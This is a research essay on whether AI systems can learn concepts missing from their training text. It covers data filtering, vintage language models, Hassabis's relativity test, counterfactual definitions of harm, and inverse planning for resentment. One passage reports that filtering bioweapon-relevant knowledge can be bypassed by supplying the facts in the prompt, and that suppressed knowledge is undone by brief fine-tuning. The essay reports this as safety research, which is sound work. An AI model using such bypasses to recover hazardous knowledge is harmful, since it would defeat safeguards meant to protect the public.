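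The size of the corpus probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier work. Models trained on little text had not learned some of these constructions well, so filtering could not lower their performance much. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose constructions that depend on small sets of words or rare types of sentence. A model that has never read a correct use of "anymore" has little chance of learning how the word is used. Chance may also explain some of the differences, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

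They found facts much harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both places, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless its name was very common. On the facts that Wikipedia had originally supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5 per cent to 17.3. The filtered models also got some answers right that the complete models had got wrong. With "Warsaw" missing from the text, for example, a model could stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague instead, without having learned anything new about Prague.

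### Removing the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find the indirect evidence for the same 15 constructions and remove it too. They first estimated how much each training sentence had influenced a model's grammar, using the approximation

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights it would have if trained without sentence i, and N for the number of training sentences. The function f measures how badly the model does on the pairs of test sentences. The terms gᵢ and q describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's error on sentence i and on the test pairs, and H describes how those effects change as the weights move. Roughly, a sentence gets a high score if learning to predict it also improves the model's grammar.

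The researchers adjusted these scores so that a few sentences with unusually large effects would not dominate. They then set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus) from the rest, and trained new models. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 constructions, in each of five versions of the model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one construction lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was fairly specific.

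Many of the removed sentences shared part of the construction's structure. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." An influential training sentence for that construction was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has no clause beginning with "who", but it has a plural subject and a matching "themselves". Vocabulary alone mattered less, since removing 60,000 sentences chosen for sharing words with the test did less damage.

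These results make it plausible that models learn a construction by combining parts of it from many sentences. When Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences together by influence, a median of only 5.7 per cent of the top 60,000 contained the construction. But they did not check the removed sentences by hand, so some may have contained the construction after all. The largest losses also tended to be on constructions that the complete models had barely learned.

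If a network learns about resentment in a similar way, the useful evidence could be scattered across stories, court reports and the introductions to recipes. Removing 60,000 sentences would leave most of it in place. No existing parser can recognise partial descriptions of resentment the way a program can recognise parts of a grammatical construction.

### A model that never read about a dangerous subject

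O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a whole topic from the training text, the areas of biology that might help someone develop a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a specialist list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

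The filtered models did much worse on questions about related but harmless biology, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. Developers can instead train a model to suppress knowledge it has already learned, but others can usually undo this within a few hundred training steps.

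Damage to a finished network can be even easier to reverse. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) showed this with small models trained to pick out names in text. The researchers ranked each model's neurons, its individual units, by how strongly they responded to place names, and disabled the top half. In one model this cut the overall score for recognising names from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers had taken over the role of the disabled ones, and many of them had already responded to similar words. The retraining data labelled the place names, so the researchers were in effect teaching the concept again.

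O'Brien and colleagues found that supplying the missing information in the prompt was an easy way around their filter, because the filtered models could then use it. This suggests that the filter had removed specialist facts but left many of the concepts needed to understand them. A person who has never studied a subject can often follow a page about it for the same reason.

Filtering has worked for biology, but it might not make a model equally ignorant of resentment. One good novel may contain everything a reader needs to work out what resentment is, while no novel would let them work out the result of a specialist experiment.

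### Does a model need to read abuse to recognise it?

A filter can also remove examples of something but leave its name. Developers often do this with toxic text, such as insults and hateful remarks, because they don't want a model to imitate it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the filtered text produced toxic writing less often but were worse at identifying it.

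*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at classifying toxic passages, and their internal pattern for toxicity was less entangled with the patterns for other features. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. However, too much toxic text in training could make toxicity harder to steer.

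One plausible explanation is that a model that rarely encounters abuse gains little from representing it separately. If abuse is common, distinguishing it from ordinary anger or coarse humour helps the model predict the text that follows. The model would then be learning something from the examples that it could not learn from the word "toxic" alone.

However, these experiments vary the number of examples and leave the vocabulary largely unchanged, so they don't show whether a model would form the same distinction if the text contained abuse but no words for it. Toxicity is also different from harm, since friends may insult each other without making anyone worse off, and a polite letter can ruin someone.

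### Why absence is hard to certify

Even a passage with fixed wording is hard to remove completely. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted the exact passages from the training text and trained a new model, which could still finish up to 40 per cent of them. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more tokens in a row with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

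For every surviving passage the researchers looked up, they found near-copies that the filter had missed, so the surviving passages were not a sign of creativity. Under the strictest filter, most of what survived followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues made copies of a social media post, replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained models on these copies. The replaced tokens differed from copy to copy. The models learned to reproduce the whole post, even though a search of the training text for long phrases from it would have found none.

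Concepts are harder to trace because they have no fixed wording. A text may describe resentment as bitterness, a feud or a chip on someone's shoulder. Even if a filter removed all of these, the text might still contain "anger", "unfair" and "forgive". A reader could combine such words into something close to the working definition of resentment. In the terms of Beth's theorem, the remaining vocabulary might be enough to define the missing word.

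A model's success is easy to explain if the filter is too weak, but with too strict a filter, it is almost certain to fail. A model that had never read about anger, unfairness or mistaken beliefs would probably do badly on any test of resentment, and we would learn little from its failure about the importance of the word.

An experimenter could learn more by training three models on different versions of the text. The first version would omit the words for resentment and the passages that explain it, but keep the stories in which people act on it. The second would keep the words and explanations but omit the stories, and the third would omit the same amount of text at random. Each model would be given a new story about a sister whose parents left the family shop to her brother, and would predict how she treats him when he asks for a loan. If the model trained without the words did about as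 well as the one trained with random text removed, and the model trained without the stories did worse, that would be good evidence that the stories mattered more than the words.

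## Can a system reason its way to a concept missing from everything it has read?

Even if a filter removed every trace of a concept from what a system reads, the system might still work it out. It could combine concepts it already has into a definition, as someone who knows about anger, wrongs and long memories could describe resentment. It could infer an unstated fact or rule from scattered evidence. Or it could replace the framework in which people had posed a problem, as Albert Einstein did when he gave up the assumption that all observers share one time. Fodor's argument doesn't rule out combining concepts, because the learner already has the parts. It is a stronger objection to changing frameworks, because the old concepts may not be enough.

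Because researchers know which ideas emerged after a given date, they can study these possibilities with vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before that date. Telling a modern model to forget what came later is a poor substitute. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to a question only through cause and effect.

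### Old parts in new combinations

Talkie, which has 13 billion weights, is the largest vintage model its makers know of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Asked what a "smartphone" might be in 2026, talkie described a round box about the size of a watch, with a diaphragm and a mouthpiece, joined by a flexible cable to an ear-shaped receiver (Webtekno, *1930'dan Sonrasını Bilmeyen Yapay Zekâ Modeli Geliştirildi*). The device would carry a voice to a room fifty feet away and help generals talk to their staff. Each of these parts belongs to the telephones of 1930, and the "phone" in "smartphone" is a hint to use them.

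Levine and his colleagues also gave vintage models a few short computer programs as examples and asked them to write new ones, although no digital computer existed when the training texts were written. One example shifted every letter of a message five places forward in the alphabet. By changing a plus sign to a minus, talkie produced a program that undid the shift. Levine and his colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the models had 100 attempts at each problem, so a change of one character could have been luck. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small modification of an example.

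The output is harder to interpret when a model has less to learn from. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875 and gave it modern terms to explain. For "computer" it wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied". They argue that texts of the period mentioned computation mainly in connection with insurance tables and medical statistics, and that the model therefore moved from computers to calculation, statistics, statistics of life and death, and finally diseased lungs.

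That chain is their interpretation of a single output, and they did not measure its steps. A simpler explanation is that a small model that can't continue a passage sensibly may fall back on a common type of sentence, and 7 per cent of the training documents were medical. The same model wrote about an air pump when asked about an "airplane".

"Computer" wasn't a new word in 1875 either. It meant a person who did calculations, and Charles Babbage's plans for calculating machines had been in print for decades. A Victorian who stretched the old concept might have imagined a mechanical clerk and inferred that it would need instructions but never get tired. A new concept would support inferences that the old one didn't, such as that one machine could do any task that someone can write as a list of steps. The sentence about the lung supports neither kind of inference, so it isn't even a good example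 of a stretched concept.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports similar answers from a model trained on Classical Chinese. The model used flawless grammar to explain "artificial intelligence" through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. The modern Chinese term contains an old character for wisdom, so the model may have been responding to that character without forming any idea of a thinking machine.

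### The unnamed city

Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could infer something that no single passage in its training text stated. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), they trained an existing language model further on the distances between named cities and one city identified only by a code. The distances to two cities usually leave two possible locations, and the distance to a third shows which is correct. After training, the model could state that the city was Paris and answer questions that depended on this, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

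In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. The models did not succeed reliably, particularly when they were small or the structure they had to learn was complex.

Two follow-ups from 2025 help explain what these models learn. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example calling the telegraph a major recent invention. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that in many experiments of this kind, the extra training has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity,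 which steers it towards a general concept.

The training in these experiments may often make an existing concept more active rather than building a new one. The models had all already read about Paris, biased coins and the nineteenth century. Similarly, a model that has read a lot about resentment might recognise it from fragments about a person with an unnamed condition, but it would be finding the right word for a concept it could already have had. The city experiment would be more informative if the original training text had never mentioned Paris. The model might then infer that a large city is at that spot, and researchers would need to test for that inference without expecting the model to name the city.

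### A new reading of an old symbol

A change of framework may need no new word at all. Before 1905, physicists had formulas for converting measurements made by one observer into those of another moving at speed v. The formula for time was

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and position of an event for the first observer and c is the speed of light. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, recounts that predecessors of Einstein such as Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time, useful for calculation. Einstein took it to be the time that the moving observer's clocks really show. The symbols stayed the same, but it now followed that two clocks that start together will disagree if one of them goes on a journey and comes back. Filtering a word from the training text would do nothing to test for this kind of change.

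*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a modern language model with 20 billion weights can at least recognise such a change. The model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory. It judged five pairs, three from the history of science and two invented, twelve times each. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the usual names, but only 48 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names with arbitrary ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

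Relativity was the exception, with 100 per cent in both conditions. The researchers point out that the square root in the formula is recognisable whatever the letters are called. Memory may not explain the whole effect, because the model's score also fell from 83 per cent to 25 on the invented pairs, which it presumably could not have read about. Meaningful names probably gave it clues of another kind. Five pairs and one fairly small model are not much evidence, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's fluent account of how Einstein reinterpreted time as a sign that it could do something similar.

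### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Such a model could not have memorized the theory. Nobody has yet run this test with a model that had a serious chance of passing.

The nearest attempt is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which concerns slightly earlier physics. Hla first trained its model, GPT-1900, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts and 32,489 question-answer pairs. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, he next used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The prompts presented evidence from radioactive decay, the light that hot objects give off,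 and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to work out why the old physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

The score doesn't measure how much the model discovered on its own, because the model had help. The physics texts ran up to 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version the physics models were built on. Max Planck had proposed in December 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, so the texts may have contained one of the ideas the model was supposed to find. Modern language models also wrote the answers used to train it for conversation. Hla chose the observations knowing which ones had turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from thousands of others.

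talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because its training text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computing machine.

A closer match is TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained its 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. They mention Hassabis's test as a use for such models but didn't attempt it. Most of their effort went into keeping later knowledge out. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. To turn the model into an assistant, they used answers taken from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word not in its source, apart from a short list of grammatical words.

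### Did the future leak in?

One way to check a model's cutoff is to test how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each description, divided by its length in bytes, so a higher score means worse prediction. For talkie, the score rose after 1930 and was highest for events of the 1950s and 1960s. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes that researchers should compare such a rise with a control model's results, since later events might be harder to predict for other reasons. Luo's team used a modern model as a control, and its score stayed fairly flat over the decades.

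An average can't rule out individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked several vintage models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, and another language model marked the answers. For events before the cutoff, the table gives the share of answers with the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. For later events, it gives the share with any such detail, with or without the right year. The last column shows scores on easy school science questions for versions of the models without conversation training. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

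| Model | Cutoff | Weights (billions) | Earlier events, correct | Later events, some knowledge | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 34.5% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

The low leakage figures are less reassuring than they look. TimeCapsule showed no knowledge of later events, but it also failed every question about earlier ones. Such questions can detect a leak only in a model that retains its training text, so leakage may become a bigger problem as vintage models improve.

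Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that the library catalogue had misdated to 1882, the year the series began. talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a filter designed to catch anachronisms.

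Modern material can leak in at other stages too. Levine and colleagues avoided modern programs for transcribing scanned pages, because these sometimes insert modern facts into old books. But they used a modern language model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers during its conversation training, and after this stage an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists common on the web.

The most important check for Hassabis's test is to search the training text for the physics itself, in whatever words people used for it. Even a single footnote about curved space might help a system derive a theory of gravity, while a leak about Roosevelt would hardly help.

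### Finding the starting point

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that a language model would fail the test even with perfect data. His argument concerns how Einstein found his premises. Objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. In Newton's physics, this follows if the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

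In 1907 Einstein imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy adds a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet both at once, so to her they seem to fall together. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent, which would explain why everything falls at the same rate.

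From there, some of the consequences take only a few lines. Suppose a ray of light crosses a lift of width L, at right angles to a lift acceleration of a. The crossing takes about L/c seconds, and in that time the lift gains a height of

d ≈ aL² / 2c².

To a physicist inside an accelerating lift, a ray of light crossing it seems to bend downwards. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, gravity must bend light too. In a lift three metres wide that accelerates at the rate objects fall on Earth, the ray seems to bend by less than a millionth of a billionth of a metre, so nobody could have learned this by observing lifts.

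Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly carry out deductions like this, and could derive the complete theory if given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, but he doubts that it could form those assumptions itself. They could not be deduced, because the deduction started from them. He argues that they could not be extracted from data either, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been simpler than revising the theory of space and time. According to Zahavy, Einstein got further by imagining what it would feel like to fall, which a system that has only read about falling can't do. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in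 which they can act and see what happens.

The point about error is strong. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's force shows that a learner can be accurate without finding the underlying law. But Einstein had a source of error besides observations. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while relativity allows no signal to travel faster than light. This contradiction was in print, and Zahavy accepts that an AI system might find contradictions in the scientific literature, but he replies that finding one is different from knowing how to resolve it.

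Zahavy's claim about bodily experience has less support. Einstein did say that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and a physicist who reasons with images before finding words for them is a good example of someone having a concept before a name for it. But many people have felt a lift start to move, and almost none of them have drawn Einstein's conclusion from it, so the feeling was not enough. It is also unclear whether the feeling was necessary, since it was already published that objects fall at the same rate. Zahavy offers one historical case and no experiment in which a model with simulated experience succeeds where a text-only model fails.

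His history also reveals a weakness in Hassabis's choice of date. Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight, although his value was half the correct one. A model trained on all the physics printed up to 1911 could therefore have read the premise that Zahavy considers the hardest part. It would still need to find the idea that mass curves space and time, but testing whether it could find the premise would require a cutoff before 1907. The 1913 cutoff could give a model even more help, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory that year. However, these papers were in German, and TypewriterLM's text is in English.

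### Small models and bad scans

People who expect language models to pass eventually can argue that failure so far would mean very little, because vintage models are still weak. TypewriterLM got more than half of the easy school science questions wrong. Some of those questions may have been unfair, since part of its difficulty with modern tests comes from their style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in older English, its score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while a modern model's fell from 66 to 54. But vintage models also know relatively little about their own period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests about representing the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

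The poor quality of old text is partly to blame. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on standard machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Training on text up to 1930 also doesn't guarantee that a model's output reflects what was known by then. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes a forecast by talkie that steamships in 2026 would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

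This reply explains why a failure would prove little, but gives no reason to expect that a larger model would succeed. Testing a larger model may also be hard because historical text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but a cutoff before 1907 would leave less. To match the best current models, a vintage model would have to learn far more from each page, or practise its reasoning on material that contains no hints of later physics.

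Researchers could also run such a test by building artificial worlds with hidden laws. They could use a current model at full strength and would not have to search old books for leaks. They would have to ensure that the laws were not disguised versions of familiar ones, since a model might recognise a formula by its shape, as happened with relativity. Because the designer would have to state the law to build the world, the experiment could show that a system had found a concept missing from everything it had read, but not one missing from human thought.

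## What must a system track in order to grasp harm, resentment or domination?

To build an artificial world whose hidden law involves harm, resentment or domination, a designer would first have to decide which facts make each concept apply. A log of who did what and what happened next leaves out the most important ones. Whether a drug harmed a patient depends on what would have happened without it. Whether a daughter resents her father depends on what she thinks he meant, and a master may dominate a servant because of things he could do but never does. A learner can acquire these concepts only if its data contain evidence about such facts.

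### Harm and the patient who might have lived

The working definition of harm is leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe it in *Counterfactual harm* as the most widely accepted definition.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients with a deadly disease to receive a drug or go untreated, and half of each group survives. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. The survival rates would be the same in both cases. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, makes the same point about a change to a website after which half of the users still click.

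| Type of patient | Drug does nothing | Drug reverses every fate | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50% | 0% | 0.5 − h |
| Survives only if treated | 0% | 50% | h |
| Survives only if untreated | 0% | 50% | h |
| Dies either way | 50% | 0% | 0.5 − h |

The last column shows everything the trial allows. Let h be the share of patients the drug harms, meaning those who survive only if untreated. Half of all patients survive untreated, so 0.5 − h survive either way. Half survive when treated, so 0.5 − (0.5 − h) = h survive only if treated. The remaining 0.5 − h die either way. None of these shares can be negative, so

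0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5.

Every value in that range fits the trial equally well. A bigger trial would measure the survival rates more precisely but would not narrow the range, because no patient is ever both treated and untreated. More generally, if a share p survives with the drug and a share q without it, then

max(0, q − p) ≤ h ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

These limits are equal only if everyone survives, or everyone dies, under at least one of the two options. A system could therefore predict survival as well as these records allow without representing harm, much as a network could predict orbits without representing force.

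Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young, and 90 per cent of the young and 10 per cent of the old survive, with or without the drug. Overall survival is still one half either way. But the drug can kill at most the 10 per cent of young patients who die when treated and the 10 per cent of old patients who would survive untreated, so it harms no more than 10 per cent of all patients.

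In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) show that patients' own choices can also narrow the range of how many patients the drug might harm. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that outside the trial half of all patients choose the drug, half refuse it, and everyone survives. The trial showed that only half of patients can survive on the drug, and those who chose it make up that half. The drug would therefore have killed everyone who refused it, so it harms exactly half of all patients. Now suppose that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who refused it lived. By the same reasoning, those who refused would have survived either way, the others would have died either way, and the drug harms nobody. Both conclusions assume that people respond to the drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it.

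In a less extreme example, Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which a drug raises survival from 21 to 49 per cent among both men and women. A survey finds that 70 per cent of men take the drug and that 70 per cent of those survive, which is 49 per cent of all men. The trial showed that only 49 per cent of men would survive on the drug, so all the men who avoided it would have died if they had taken it. But 70 per cent of them survived without it, so the drug would harm 21 per cent of all men. The survey results for women imply that the drug harms none of them, although survival rates in the trial were the same for both sexes.

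A learner can also rely on assumptions about how the drug works. One is that it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers a weaker assumption, that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of surviving. It uses Mueller and Pearl's survival rates with a different survey. Based on the trial alone, the drug could harm up to 21 per cent of patients, and adding the survey lowers this limit to 16 per cent. The weaker assumption then lowers it to 11.5 per cent, and the stronger one to zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) obtains tighter limits from a diagram of what causes what, even if only part of the diagram is known.

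The meaning of "would have survived" is less clear if survival is partly a matter of chance. Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of surviving, with or without the drug. If the outcomes with and without the drug are independent, a quarter of patients die with the drug but would have lived without it. Under the models that Watson and Beckers use, the drug harms these patients, though most people would hesitate to say it had harmed anyone. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened otherwise, unless the laws of physics and the present state of the universe determine everything that follows.

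Evidence of how a treatment works can resolve some of these doubts. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die of the disease. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Both leave 80 per cent alive, but the first harms nobody, whereas the second harms 10 per cent, because half of the people it kills would have survived untreated. Notes on the cause of each death would distinguish the two treatments.

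Ordinary writing contains a lot of information about what causes harm and what could prevent it. A novel or an inquest report often explains why someone died and what might have saved them, so a language model may have better evidence about harm than a system trained on a million rows of survival data.

### Causes, alternatives and defaults

Even complete knowledge of what would have happened doesn't always settle whether an act was harmful. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

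The account also has trouble with omissions. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues therefore require, first, that the act, rather than some alternative, caused a worse outcome rather than a better one, and second, that the outcome falls below a default level of well-being. Their test for causes lets them hold some facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, they hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Batman's keeping the golf clubs does not meet the second requirement, because Robin was not entitled to expect them. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would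 be higher, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

Their definition also depends on which alternatives the learner considers. In another of their examples, a self-driving car about to hit a stationary car swerves into a fence instead, injuring its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but spared him a worse injury. Bob insists that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car can't be excused on the grounds that it spared him a worse injury.

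Richens and colleagues compare an act with a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Leaving out background circumstances, they measure the harm done by act *a* when the outcome is *y* as

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U measures how well off the person is, and taking the maximum with zero leaves out cases where the default would have been no better.

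Beckers and colleagues object that if following the standard guideline is the default, then by this measure a doctor who follows it can never harm anyone, even a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless acts as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

Both definitions need a default, which records of outcomes don't supply. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, he arguably harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, he doesn't, though the waiter may be short by the same amount. To learn the difference, a system needs evidence about what people in each place think they can count on.

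Some statisticians would rather leave harm out of medical decisions. Suppose the second treatment above improved slightly and cured 81 per cent of patients. A doctor who gave extra weight to harm might still prefer the first, and one more patient in every hundred would die. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud conclude in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that such policies generally lead to more deaths. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they add that comparing average results detects harm just as reliably if it uses the same data about patients' choices.

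Comparing treatments by how many patients would do better on each can also produce a cycle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm*. They imagine three options for people with dormant tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than without treatment, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds would do better without treatment than on weak antibiotics.

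A learner can have the concept of harm even if, as these objections suggest, it would be unwise to minimise harm. But the tuberculosis case rules out one way of representing it. Sawant and Stensrud score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), and all three treatments average 3.5. A system that stored only the average score for each treatment could not represent which of two treatments leaves more people worse off.

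### Resentment and what the other person meant

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that when someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you would normally resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson understood resentment as a response to ill will or indifference from someone we expect to show us some goodwill.

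An excuse can reduce resentment without making the injury hurt less. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes discoveries that should change our reaction to someone who hurt us, such as that he was innocently ignorant, or that someone had pushed him or threatened his life. This suggests a test for a learner that has no word for resentment. Suppose a woman has not spoken to a friend since he missed her wedding, and she now learns that he never received her invitation. A system that has grasped what is wrong between them should expect the news to soften her toward him, but not to remove her disappointment that he wasn't there.

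The learner also has to model what people expect of each other. A woman might resent her husband for forgetting her birthday, but she has no reason to resent a stranger for it. The learner must also distinguish the person who was wronged from other people. The woman's sister may be indignant on her behalf, but in Strawson's account resentment is felt by the person who was wronged, or who believes she was. That belief may be mistaken, so the learner has to model both what she thinks the other person intended and what he did intend.

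Nobody observes an intention directly, but an observer can infer one by assuming that people choose actions that suit their aims and beliefs. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. A planner works forwards from aims to actions, and the observer works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(aim | action) ∝ P(action | aim) · P(aim).

Suppose one man in ten doesn't care whether he treads on people, and such a man has a 50 per cent chance of treading on someone's foot as he passes. In an empty corridor, a considerate man can easily step round it, so his chance is only 1 per cent. If the foot gets trodden on, the probability that the man didn't care is

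(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

On a crowded train, a considerate man might have a 20 per cent chance of doing the same thing, which lowers the probability to about 0.22. The injury is the same, and the difference comes entirely from what else the man could have done.

Sean Dae Houlihan, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied inverse planning to emotions in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023). They used a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Their model infers from a player's choice how much that player cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what the player expected the opponent to do. It then compares the result with those wishes and expectations.

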